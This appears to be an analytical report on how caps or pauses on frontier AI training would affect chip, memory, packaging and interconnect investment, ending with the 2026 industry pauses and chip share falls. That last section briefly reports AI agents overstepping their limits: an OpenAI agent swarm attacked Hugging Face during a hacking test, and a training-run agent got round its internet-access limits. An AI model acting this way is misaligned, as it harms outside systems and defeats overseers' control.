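A supplier decides how much capacity to add by comparing what it has with the orders it expects when the new lines open. Investment therefore responds much more strongly to changes in demand than output does. In the invented example below, a supplier can make 100 units a year, has orders for 130 and expects orders for 200 in two years. It adds exactly enough capacity to meet expected orders, and its machines don't wear out.

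| Units a year | No restriction | 20% of orders removed | 20% removed and growth halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders now | 130 | 104 | 104 |
| Output now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Orders expected in two years | 200 | 160 | 132 |
| Capacity to add | 100 | 60 | 32 |

If orders are 1.3 times capacity (r = 1.3), the supplier can lose 20 per cent of its orders and still run at full capacity. But it then needs to add 40 per cent less capacity if demand keeps growing at the same rate, and 68 per cent less if growth halves.

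The effect of a restriction on chip production depends as much on how long people expect it to last as on how many orders it removes. A pause that everyone expects to end after six months would be over long before a factory begun today made its first wafer, so the supplier has little reason to change its plans. An open-ended restriction gives the supplier more reason to change them, because it can't tell whether demand will have returned by the time the factory opens. The longer a factory takes to build, the longer the supplier must expect a restriction to last before changing its decision to build.

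Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, said in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that if the biggest buyers began to pace their spending, perhaps because AI laboratories were developing new models more slowly, "chipmakers would feel it quickly". New orders and share prices could well react quickly even while the factories are full.

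A supplier that became unsure of demand while building a factory could also finish the building and put off buying the machines. According to VerWey, the building accounts for only 20 to 40 per cent of the capital cost of a factory on a new site, and most of the rest goes on machines. When demand returned, the supplier would save the time needed for permits and construction but would still have to wait for the machines.

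### The cost of building quickly

*GATE* includes a formula for how the cost of computing rises when the world adds it faster. If g is the computing power added in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock, the formula can be written as

total spending ÷ spending without bottlenecks = ((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × g)

The timescale a measures how slowly suppliers must expand to avoid paying extra, and the exponent χ sets how steeply costs rise if they expand faster. For computing, a defaults to 2 years, with a range of 1 to 4, and χ defaults to 4, with a range of 3 to 5. At these defaults, expanding the existing stock by a quarter in a year costs about twice as much as it would without bottlenecks, expanding it by half costs 3.75 times as much, and doubling it costs ten times as much.

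These multiples are too high to take literally. The raw computing power of the world's AI chips recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that speed the formula would multiply costs by more than 20. Buyers have not paid anywhere near 20 times the normal price. The exponent is also a judgement rather than a measurement. *GATE* uses 2 for ordinary capital and assumes that chip supply is considerably harder to expand. Still, the formula does capture the fact that suppliers have to pay more for machines, materials and staff when they expand quickly.

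The same curve applies when spending falls. Suppose buyers had planned to double the stock in a year and then halved their spending. At the default values, they would still add 77 per cent of the computing they had planned, because much of the money they saved would have paid for speed. With the milder values that *GATE* uses for ordinary capital (an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year), they would add 58 per cent. In both cases, chip production falls proportionally less than AI companies' budgets.

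But catching up afterwards is expensive. At the default values, adding half the original stock in each of two years costs 3.75 units, where one unit is the price of the original stock without bottlenecks. Adding nothing in the first year and the full amount in the second costs 10 units, or 2.7 times as much. With the milder values, it costs 1.2 times as much. These calculations leave out improvements in chips and any change in the stock between the two years. The results favour Ellen's side of the argument, because if a restriction did stop suppliers from expanding, developers couldn't cheaply recover the lost growth when it ended.

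The formula leaves out waiting times, half-built factories and queues of customers. In its article on lead times, Epoch AI acknowledges that models like *GATE* don't represent steps that must happen one after another. In the formula, a buyer can always get more chips this year by paying enough, but a real buyer may have to wait for a factory no matter how much it offers.

### TSMC's caution and its customers' promises

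TSMC was slow to respond to the AI boom. The rush to build AI computing began in late 2022, but the company's capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. TSMC plans production from its customers' yearly forecasts, and it had reason to distrust a sudden rise in them. After the pandemic surge in technology spending, it had idle production lines and lower profit margins, as Maruccia recounts.

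In July 2026 TSMC raised its forecast for the year's capital spending to between $60 billion and $64 billion, from the upper end of a $52 billion to $56 billion range, according to The Business Times' *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (2026). The same month it added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Figures in Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* imply that it spent $26.8 billion in the first half of the year. It was soon building and equipping around 20 factories at once, up from the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

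TSMC's caution could make its investment less sensitive to a restriction than the invented supplier's. If that supplier had trusted only part of the forecast, it might have planned capacity for 150 units instead of 200. A restriction that lowered expected orders to 160 would then give it no reason to change its plan. If expected orders fell to 132, it would add 32 units instead of 50, cutting its expansion by 36 per cent, compared with 68 per cent if it had planned for 200. But a company that has had idle production lines may react strongly to the first sign of falling demand. TSMC has been slow to increase investment during the boom since 2022, but that record doesn't show how quickly it would cut investment if demand fell.

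Contracts would delay a fall in orders. Anthropic must pay most of what it has promised for computing whether or not it uses the capacity, which gives cloud companies some security when they order chips. Chip designers in turn make advance purchase commitments to TSMC and the memory makers. According to Epoch AI, major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the lithography machines. If SK Hynix accepts, the customer takes on much of the risk that demand will fall, so SK Hynix could finish the line even if it expected fewer orders. The customer would also want the memory it had paid for.

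However, a commitment to buy protects a supplier less than payment in advance, because the buyer may later be unable to pay. Maruccia points out that this might happen to customers if the AI boom collapsed. A training restriction could have the same effect if it ruined the prospects of a heavily indebted AI company.

### Which factories could make something else

The effect of a fall in AI orders also depends on who else wants what the factories can make. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor wafers.

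These figures come from Epoch AI, which estimated how many chips each designer had sold, mostly from company revenue, and added Nvidia's and AMD's inventories of unsold chips. It then multiplied the number of chips by the wafers, packaging and memory in each, and divided by estimated world supply. It estimated wafer supply from TSMC's revenue and likely prices, packaging supply from the analysts' capacity estimates, and memory supply from Micron's estimates of the market's value. A mistake in any of these would change the shares, but hardly enough to close the gap between 12 and 90 per cent.

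According to quarterly estimates Epoch AI published in May 2026, the four designers took nearly all CoWoS capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, then 80 to 85 per cent after TSMC expanded it. By the second half of 2025 they were taking nearly all HBM. They took about 11 per cent of advanced wafers, close to the earlier estimate.

For most of this period, AI companies could get more processor wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers, without waiting for a new factory. The Decoder, using SemiAnalysis's term, calls phones a "release valve" because their wafers can be redirected to AI chips. SemiAnalysis calculated that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for phones could make about 700,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, if there was enough memory for them.

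TSMC could also switch wafers back to phone chips if AI orders fell, but this is becoming harder as AI takes up more of its advanced lines. SemiAnalysis expected AI's share of 3-nanometre output to rise from just under 60 per cent in 2026 to 86 per cent in 2027. The 12 per cent figure for 2025 also covered older 4- and 5-nanometre processes, so part of the rise from 2025 to 2026 comes from counting fewer processes. The rest comes from nearly all the leading accelerators moving to the 3-nanometre process in 2026.

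Suppose a halt to capability research removed 55 per cent of AI orders and there was no backlog. In 2025 TSMC would have lost about 7 per cent of the work on its advanced lines, and phone and computer makers might have taken up most of that capacity. In 2027 it would lose 47 per cent of the work on its 3-nanometre lines. Customers outside AI would be using only 14 per cent of those lines, and they would have to more than quadruple their orders to fill the gap. AI chip output would fall in both years, but in 2027 TSMC would also have a strong reason to stop expanding.

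If AI orders fell, memory makers could shift at least part of their capacity to memory for phones and PCs, though the machines that stack HBM would be used less. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, according to The Decoder, so the freed wafers could produce far more memory. Memory prices would probably drop, as they have in earlier downturns, which would make phones cheaper and might help TSMC sell some of its spare wafers.

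TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines have few customers outside AI. If AI orders fell below the lines' capacity, some would stand idle until orders recovered, and TSMC would have little reason to add more.

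## Does the growth of interconnect bandwidth depend on frontier training?

Links inside a rack depend much less on frontier training than links between data centres do. Companies need fast links inside a rack to serve their largest models to customers, so they would keep buying them if training were capped. Few tasks other than very large training runs need tens of thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, or chips in different cities to work on one model.

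### What chips send one another during training

A large model is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and passes the results (activations) to the next layer. In each training step, the model processes a batch of tokens. The chips then calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in each parameter that would reduce the model's errors.

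No single chip could train a frontier model. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) calculates the hardware needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The model's parameters, gradients and related data would fill the memory of at least 102 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Finishing the training run in 60 days would take about 18,500 H100s, close to the 16,000 or more that Meta reported using. Developers divide the work among chips in four ways, and usually combine several.

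In data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups must combine their gradients at every step so that the copies stay identical. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of a gradient as the number of parameters times the bytes used for each. For Llama at two bytes per parameter, that is 810 gigabytes per copy.

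Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. A chip sends its activations to the chip that holds the next layers and later receives gradients back from it. With 8,192 tokens in the pipeline, each transfer in Llama is 268 megabytes. Transfers above 32 megabytes are common in large models, according to *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025).

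Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications within a layer across chips. Each chip computes only part of the result, so the chips must add their parts together before any can continue. If eight GPUs split each of Llama's layers and process the same 8,192 tokens, each GPU sends 470 megabytes in a single exchange. Each GPU would need 235 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to finish the exchange in two milliseconds. Over a scale-out link at 50 gigabytes per second, it would take more than nine milliseconds.

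Expert parallelism splits a mixture-of-experts model across chips. Some of the model's layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them, such as eight of 256 in DeepSeek-V3. Different chips hold different experts, so every such layer needs one exchange to send tokens out and another to bring the results back. At 50 gigabytes per second, a 200-megabyte exchange takes several milliseconds, and these delays can add up to hundreds or thousands of milliseconds per training step, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026).

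Developers try to keep tensor and expert parallelism inside the scale-up network, where links are fastest. Meta split Llama into 16 pipeline stages and used tensor parallelism across eight GPUs in each stage, so one copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs. DeepSeek spread its experts over eight servers and had to send much of the expert traffic over the slower scale-out network. It used H800s, which Nvidia had made with slower links to comply with US export rules.

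### How long an exchange takes

Xu and colleagues estimate the time for an exchange in which data may pass through several rounds:

exchange time = rounds × latency per round + data sent per chip ÷ bandwidth

Suppose a developer trains 145 copies of Llama on 128 GPUs each, or 18,560 GPUs in all. Each GPU holds about 3.16 billion parameters, so its share of the gradient is 6.3 gigabytes. A common method arranges the matching GPUs of all the copies in a ring and passes partial sums round it until every GPU has the total. For n copies, each GPU sends 2(n − 1)/n times its own share:

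data sent per chip = 2 × 144/145 × 6.3 gigabytes ≈ 12.6 gigabytes

| Scale-out link | Bandwidth per GPU | Time to exchange gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 12.5 gigabytes per second | 1.0 seconds |
| 400 gigabits per second | 50 gigabytes per second | 0.25 seconds |

If each batch contains 16 million tokens and the GPUs run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the arithmetic for one step takes about 5.3 seconds. If the GPUs start exchanging gradients only after they finish the arithmetic, the faster link shortens the whole step from 6.3 to 5.6 seconds. In practice the developer gains less, because GPUs can send the gradients for some layers while calculating the others.

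Latency hardly matters here. The ring takes 288 rounds, which add about three milliseconds in total, assuming a latency of 10 microseconds per round. Even a thousand kilometres of fibre, which delays a signal by about five milliseconds, would be tolerable because the exchange happens only once every few seconds.

Latency becomes the limit when chips exchange small messages often. The two terms in the formula are equal when the data sent in a round equals latency times bandwidth, which is 2.25 megabytes for a latency of 5 microseconds and a bandwidth of 450 gigabytes per second. A chip's share of a gradient is thousands of times larger than that. Inference sends a great many messages that each carry one token's activations, and these are far smaller than 2.25 megabytes.

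### What inference needs

When a model answers a user, it writes one token at a time. In Llama, the activations for one token take up 33 kilobytes, which would cross a 450-gigabyte-per-second link in less than a tenth of a microsecond. But tensor parallelism might need two exchanges between chips in each of Llama's 126 layers, or 252 per token. If users expect a token every 10 to 25 milliseconds and the exchanges can use at most a tenth of that time, each exchange has to finish within 4 to 10 microseconds. Since sending the data takes so little of that time, more bandwidth would hardly help, but putting fewer switches between the chips would reduce the delay.

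When a server handles many users at once, the chips exchange larger messages. In this example, bandwidth matters as much as latency once the chips process about 70 tokens together. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) reports the same shift in measurements on Nvidia's older A100 GPUs, where latency was the main constraint with small batches and bandwidth was with large ones. The speed of the exchanges levelled off at about 250 gigabytes per second, below the nominal 600. The shortfall may be smaller than it looks, because Nvidia's nominal figure counts traffic in both directions.

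A model has to process the user's prompt before it generates a reply. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the eight GPUs in the earlier example make the same 470-megabyte exchanges as in training. A company that never trained another model would therefore still want hundreds of gigabytes per second between the chips that hold a copy of its model.

But it would need those links only within each copy of the model. Meta serves Llama 3.1 405B on groups of 16 H100s, and DeepSeek used groups of at least 32 GPUs to process prompts with DeepSeek-V3. Groups answering different customers don't need to exchange data with each other, whereas in training every copy has to combine its gradients with all the others. So a company can serve millions of customers from thousands of separate groups of chips, but to train one model on all those chips, it needs a network that joins them.

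Mixture-of-experts models need larger groups of chips because all the experts have to be in memory, even though each token uses only a few. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or the memory of at least 20 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. But these models don't necessarily need more bandwidth per chip. According to *Inference economics of language models* (2025), expert parallelism sends no more data than tensor parallelism when each token uses far more experts than there are groups of chips holding them.

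Google's latest chips are good evidence of what inference needs, because the company now designs separate versions for training and for serving. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, describe the two. The training chip, TPU 8t, has twice the scale-up bandwidth of the previous generation and up to four times the scale-out bandwidth. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* reports that the serving chip, TPU 8i, also got twice the scale-up bandwidth, to help it run mixture-of-experts models. Its 19.2 terabits per second equals the training chip's. Google could have saved money by giving the serving chip slower links, and it chose not to. (The company also intends TPU 8i for reinforcement learning, so not all of the demand for its links comes from customers.)

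Google also rearranged the links between its serving chips to reduce latency. Its training chips form a three-dimensional grid, in which a message between the two most distant of 1,024 chips takes 16 hops. The new arrangement, called Boardfly, reduces this to at most seven, and Google claims it cuts latency by up to half for communication-heavy work. Google invested in lower latency here mainly to serve models and run reinforcement learning, and kept the grid for its largest training runs, whereas Ellen argued that scaling up models attracts investment in connecting chips with less delay.

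Nvidia sells one design for its scale-up links, called NVLink, and markets it for both training and inference. Suppliers have an incentive to claim many uses for their products, so this is weaker evidence than Google's decision to pay for scale-up links on a chip meant mainly for serving.

### How fast the links are improving

Nvidia has raised NVLink's bandwidth with every generation since 2020. An A100 from that year had 600 gigabytes per second, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia NVLink Fusion delivers 14x more bandwidth than PCIe Gen5*. That figure counts both directions, so the GPU could send 300 gigabytes per second. The table compares later chips' one-way bandwidth with their speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training.

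| GPU and year of introduction | Scale-up bandwidth, one way (gigabytes per second) | 16-bit arithmetic (10¹⁵ operations per second) | Bandwidth ÷ arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 2022 | 450 | 0.99 | 455 |
| B200, 2024 | 900 | 2.25 | 400 |
| Rubin, 2026 | 1,500 | 4.0 | 375 |

Rubin's bandwidth is lower than Nvidia first announced. At the launch in January 2026, Nvidia quoted 3,600 gigabytes per second in both directions, according to IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA NVLink*, and Nvidia's NVLink page lists that number as a preliminary specification. Nvidia's current specification for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, lists 3,000 per GPU. With the earlier number, the ratio in the last column would be 450, almost the same as for the H100.

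From the H100 to Rubin, scale-up bandwidth per GPU grew by about 35 per cent a year and 16-bit arithmetic throughput by about 42 per cent. Throughput for 8-bit arithmetic, which developers increasingly use, grew by about 72 per cent a year, from about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on an H100 to 17.5 × 10¹⁵ on a Rubin GPU. Smaller numbers also take less bandwidth to send, so this doesn't mean that chips spend a growing share of their time waiting for data.

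Creative Strategies' *Google’s TPU Strategy Offers a Clearer View of the Next AI Bottleneck* compares Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, with TPU 8t. Scale-up bandwidth doubled from 9.6 to 19.2 terabits per second, or from 600 to 1,200 gigabytes per second in each direction. Arithmetic per chip rose about 2.7-fold, but without a switch to 4-bit numbers it would have risen by less than 40 per cent, more slowly than bandwidth.

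Scale-out links have recently improved even faster. Google raised its links from 100 to 400 gigabits per second per chip in one generation. Nvidia's Rubin racks have 225 gigabytes per second of external bandwidth per GPU in each direction, some of which may carry storage traffic. That is 4.5 times the 50 gigabytes per second of a 400-gigabit link, a common speed for an H100.

Total world bandwidth also grows because factories make more chips. If the computing power sold keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year and arithmetic per chip grows by 42 per cent, the number of chips sold must grow by about 76 per cent. Scale-up bandwidth per chip grows by 35 per cent a year, so the total bandwidth sold would grow about 2.4-fold. If the number of chips sold stayed flat but each chip kept improving, the bandwidth sold would grow by only 35 per cent a year. These figures assume that every chip sold improves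 at the pace of Nvidia's best GPU. A restriction that slowed chip production would therefore substantially slow the growth of bandwidth, even if it had no effect on link design.

### Who pays for faster links

Scale-up links come with the chips. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 216 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth inside it and 32.4 terabytes per second of connections to the outside, so 87 per cent of the bandwidth is within the rack. Nvidia's sales of these links depend on how many racks it sells, whatever customers use the racks for. Sales of scale-out switches, and of the optical transceivers that turn electrical signals into light, depend more on how customers use their chips.

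Investors have been funding start-ups that want to replace electrical connections with optical ones. In March 2026 Xscape Photonics raised $37 million from investors including Nvidia to develop laser-based links between thousands of GPUs (SiliconANGLE, *Xscape debuts its first laser-based optical interconnect after raising $37M*, 2026). A year earlier Celestial AI had raised $250 million from a group that included AMD's investment arm (SiliconANGLE, *Celestial AI raises $250M for its optical interconnect technology*, 2025). Nvidia and AMD both sell accelerators for inference as well as training, so they would still have a use for better links if frontier training runs were capped.

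Sam Altman is also one of these investors. Optics & Photonics News' *Volantis Snags US$9 Million for Photonic Interconnects* lists him as a backer of Volantis, which aims to fit the power of a server rack into a package the size of a chip. Volantis advertises the product partly for its speed at inference. Like his plans for chip factories, his investment doesn't show whether he wants the links for frontier training.

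Optical parts could also be hard to make in sufficient numbers. Mesh Optical Technologies argues that workers still assemble most of them by hand and in small quantities (Chowdhry, *Mesh Optical Technologies Raises Over $50 Million To Scale Optical Manufacturing*). If Mesh is right, suppliers need to build automated production lines before they can sell many more parts. They would have to predict demand, as chipmakers do, and optical suppliers predicted it badly in the boom that ended in 2001.

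These four investment rounds total about $350 million, or 0.05 per cent of what the largest cloud companies expected to spend in 2026. They show who is interested in optical links, but almost all spending on networks goes to buying racks, switches and transceivers.

### What became of Fathom Radiant

Ellen cited Fathom Radiant as an example of investment in lower latency, and wrote that it had started out offering optically connected supercomputers for OpenAI and had "probably shifted" to Anthropic. According to a description quoted in *What is Fathom Radiant's theory of change?*, the company wanted to build a low-latency, high-bandwidth optical network that would allow "unprecedented scaling" to models much larger than any that existed.

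There is no good evidence that an AI developer paid for Fathom Radiant's work. Built In Colorado's company profile, *Fathom Radiant*, lists the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, Jeff Bezos and "many others" as investors. Simplify's *Atomos Systems* adds two venture capital firms, Founders Fund and Playground Global. VCBacked's *Fathom Radiant* lists only $1.5 million, raised from Open Field Capital in April 2023, so its funding record must be incomplete if the other profiles are correct. None of the three profiles lists OpenAI or Anthropic, but an AI developer could still have been an unnamed investor or a customer.

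The company's later history is unclear. Its co-founder Michael Andregg has run Eon Systems, a brain emulation company, since 2024, according to The Org's *Michael Andregg*. Simplify's description of Fathom Radiant appears on a page about Atomos Systems, a small robot maker also in Boulder. Fathom Radiant may have changed its business, or Simplify may have confused the two companies.

Ellen's example shows that the prospect of larger models can attract money for networking hardware. But the known investors were venture capitalists, who could have lost interest in the company for many reasons. There is also no evidence that the company ever supplied a large training cluster. Google's and Nvidia's products are much better evidence of why links are getting faster.

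### Which links a cap would reach

A training cap affects demand for a network only if the runs it forbids would have needed that network. The table shows the largest training run that Rubin GPUs could complete in 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. It uses Nvidia's estimate that 100 megawatts can power 40,000 of these GPUs.

| Where the chips are | Rubin GPUs | Operations in 90 days, 16-bit | Operations in 90 days, 8-bit |
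|---|---|---|---|
| One rack | 72 | 9 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| One 100-megawatt data centre | 40,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| One site with a gigawatt of power | 400,000 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ |

Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, a developer could complete the largest legal run on about 8,000 Rubin GPUs with 16-bit arithmetic. The developer would need a scale-out network to connect about 110 racks, but no link to another site. Google might not need a scale-out network, because its TPU 8t chips form scale-up networks of 9,600 chips, and one such network could perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks with 8-bit arithmetic.

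Under a cap of 10²⁸, a developer would still want the fastest available network across a whole gigawatt site to train up to the limit, and with 16-bit arithmetic it might join two or more sites. A cap this high therefore mainly removes the reason to connect distant sites, whereas a low cap removes much of the reason to build bigger scale-out networks.

A network's size affects its cost because larger networks need more layers of switches. In a simple design where every chip can send at full speed to any other, two layers of 64-port switches can connect 2,048 chips. A third layer raises the limit to 65,536 but also increases the number of links per chip from two to three. Google's new scale-out network, Virgo, avoids the third layer by using switches with more ports, and connects over 134,000 training chips with only two layers. A company that served models on groups of 16 or 32 chips would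 have little use for either design.

A restriction could affect suppliers unevenly. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company planned to buy Rubin racks with 1,500 gigabytes per second of scale-up bandwidth and 225 of scale-out bandwidth per GPU. After a halt to capability research, it still buys as many racks for inference as planned but decides it needs only a third of the scale-out bandwidth. The total bandwidth it buys falls by 9 per cent, from 1,725 to 1,575 gigabytes per second per GPU, but suppliers of scale-out equipment lose two thirds of the order.

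A cap would probably cause a smaller cut than that, because companies would still run experiments, train models below the limit and do reinforcement learning, all of which use scale-out networks. A developer that moves chips between training and inference during the day, as Anthropic does, has to connect all of them well enough for training. It might also keep buying good networks so it could resume large runs as soon as the cap ended.

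Links between sites have fewer uses besides frontier training that need so much speed. Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google's software can now train one model on more than a million TPUs across several clusters. Inference doesn't need chips to work together on anything like this scale, because each group of chips handles requests from its own customers.

But training across sites may need less bandwidth than its scale suggests. In the Llama example, suppose half the copies are in one city and half in another. Each site first adds up its own gradients and then sends a single total of 810 gigabytes to the other. Doing this in one second requires 0.81 terabytes per second in each direction, or about eight 800-gigabit links. The scale-out links of the 18,560 GPUs together carry more than a thousand times as much. Long links cost far more per gigabyte than short ones, so their share of spending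 is larger than their share of bandwidth. Still, a cap could end the demand for long links without much changing the world's total bandwidth.

### Indirect effects on links inside a rack

Bandwidth inside a rack depends indirectly on frontier training, since customers can only use models that somebody has trained. If models stop growing, companies have less reason to join more chips in one scale-up network. Nesov argues in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that serving the largest models takes a lot of memory within each scale-up network, and that Nvidia's systems won't meet the needs of models with tens of trillions of parameters until 2028 or 2029. If a cap kept developers from training such models, nobody would need to build systems for them.

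Nvidia's current rack is already large enough for many existing models. It has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, and Kimi K3 would fill about a quarter of that at two bytes per parameter. The rest can hold the data the model keeps about each user's conversation. Companies serving such a model would pay for faster links if the links made answers quicker or cheaper, but they might not pay for a network of several hundred chips.

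This effect would take years to show. Nvidia has released a new generation of NVLink about every two years, and engineers settle the speed of a chip's links well before the chip goes on sale. A cap that began tomorrow would change how many Rubin racks customers order before it changed the speed of the links inside them.

### Training with less communication

Even without a restriction, demand for long-distance links could turn out lower than suppliers expect. Training methods differ widely in how much data they exchange and how quickly it must arrive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that data parallelism suits networks with high latency, because the copies of the model need to communicate only twice per batch. Researchers are also trying to exchange gradients less often or in compressed form. If two sites exchanged updates every ten steps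 instead of every step, they would send a tenth as much data.

If these methods work for the largest models, developers could train them across several sites over slower links and would spend less on long-distance networks. A cap would then remove less of that spending. But more developers might train across sites if they no longer needed an expensive network, and total traffic could rise.

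## What happened to chip demand when AI companies paused and called for a slowdown in 2026?

Demand for AI chips kept rising. Chipmakers' shares fell by several per cent in September 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown, but TSMC and Nvidia both raised their sales forecasts over the next two months. This is weak evidence about how a binding limit would affect demand, because the companies had paused only some of their training and no government had restricted the rest.

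### The pauses and Amodei's essay

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned frontier run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

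OpenAI had resumed training by 14 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). It paused again later that month, after an agent in a training run got round limits on its internet access on 20 September. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would also stop testing its most capable models and stop letting them use tools. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

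On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei's reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that a more capable swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's could cause catastrophic damage. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

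His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

None of these steps requires anyone to buy fewer chips or build fewer data centres. Amodei did support one restriction on chips, a limit on exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

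Some of Amodei's other ideas could affect chip demand if governments adopted them. According to the account of his essay in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he concedes that companies might get around limits on inputs (presumably including computing power). He suggests a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also proposes four levels of agreement with China, the highest of which is a full pause. The speed limit could restrict experiments and the use of finished models for research, which together take far more computing than final training runs. Its effect on chip orders would depend on how much of that work it stopped and whether the companies had other uses for the chips.

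### The fall in chip shares on 14 September

The essay came out on a Saturday, so most investors could not respond until late Sunday, in overnight trading of US shares, or Monday 14 September. Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks Slide After Anthropic Calls For AI Industry Slowdown* reported the overnight falls and the falls in Seoul. The Los Angeles Times gave figures for Nvidia, AMD and Intel in Monday's US session, and Asianet Newsable (2026) gave one for Broadcom.

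| Share or fund | Fall | Trading session |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 3.8% | Seoul, Monday |
| SK Hynix | More than 5% | Seoul, Monday |
| Micron | 3.9% | US, overnight |
| SanDisk, another memory maker | 4.5% | US, overnight |
| iShares Semiconductor fund | 2.8% | US, overnight |
| Nvidia | 3.4% | US, Monday |
| AMD | 4% | US, Monday |
| Broadcom | 4.8% | US, Monday |
| Intel | 6% | US, Monday |

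The overnight figures may overstate the day's losses. Some chip shares recovered or rose later on Monday, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*.

Chip shares were already falling before Amodei's warning. *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026) reported on 13 September that a gauge of US chip shares had lost 14 per cent since the Nasdaq 100 set a record in June, while the S&P 500 had risen about 0.6 per cent. Investors doubted that AI companies' earnings could justify their spending, and traders were betting that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. The semiconductor fund's overnight fall of 2.8 per cent was a fifth of the sector's earlier loss.

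Interest rates probably don't explain much of Monday's fall. Higher rates tend to hurt highly valued technology companies generally, but shares in the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike rose by nearly 14 per cent that day. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, argued that existing models are dangerous, so his customers need protection even if development slows. Investors seem to have been responding specifically to the news about AI safety. Their reasons are less clear in the days that followed, because they were also expecting a decision on rates.

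A share price depends on profits over many years, so it is a poor measure of chip orders. In a simple model of a company whose profits grow at a constant rate,

value = next year's profit ÷ (return investors require − growth rate)

Suppose investors require a return of 8 per cent and expect a company's profits to grow by 4 per cent a year. If they lower their growth forecast to 3.86 per cent, its share price falls by 3.4 per cent, as Nvidia's did. The price falls by the same amount if they keep their forecast but require a return of 8.14 per cent because interest rates have risen.

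Nvidia's share price could also have fallen because investors thought a real halt was unlikely but would badly hurt its profits. In the earlier example, a halt to all capability research cut first-year chip sales by 42 per cent. If investors thought such a halt would permanently reduce Nvidia's profits by that much and gave it an 8 per cent chance of happening, the share price should also fall by about 3.4 per cent. We can't tell from the price alone whether investors expected a certain but tiny loss or a small chance of a large one.

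SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that owns shares in OpenAI, fell 11 per cent on Monday, the biggest fall that the Los Angeles Times reported. Altman had said that this was an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to list on the stock market and that the company wouldn't do so in 2026. A listing could have helped OpenAI pay for computing. A slowdown can therefore threaten chip orders by making it harder for AI companies to raise money, even while they still have plenty of uses for chips.

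### What suppliers and investors expected

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told CNBC that the slowdown debate had "not in the least" changed his long-term outlook for AI chips. He expected demand to last, particularly as AI moved from training into inference and commercial products. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued publicly against slowing down, with the advice to "run as fast as you can", according to the Guardian, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (Liu, 2026) cites chip industry sources who said global demand for AI infrastructure would probably keep rising.

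All of them make money from selling AI chips or their parts, and a supplier that admitted doubts could lower its own share price. Nvidia was also reportedly discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Tan's reason is better evidence than his confidence, and the estimates of how developers use their chips support his view that inference is important.

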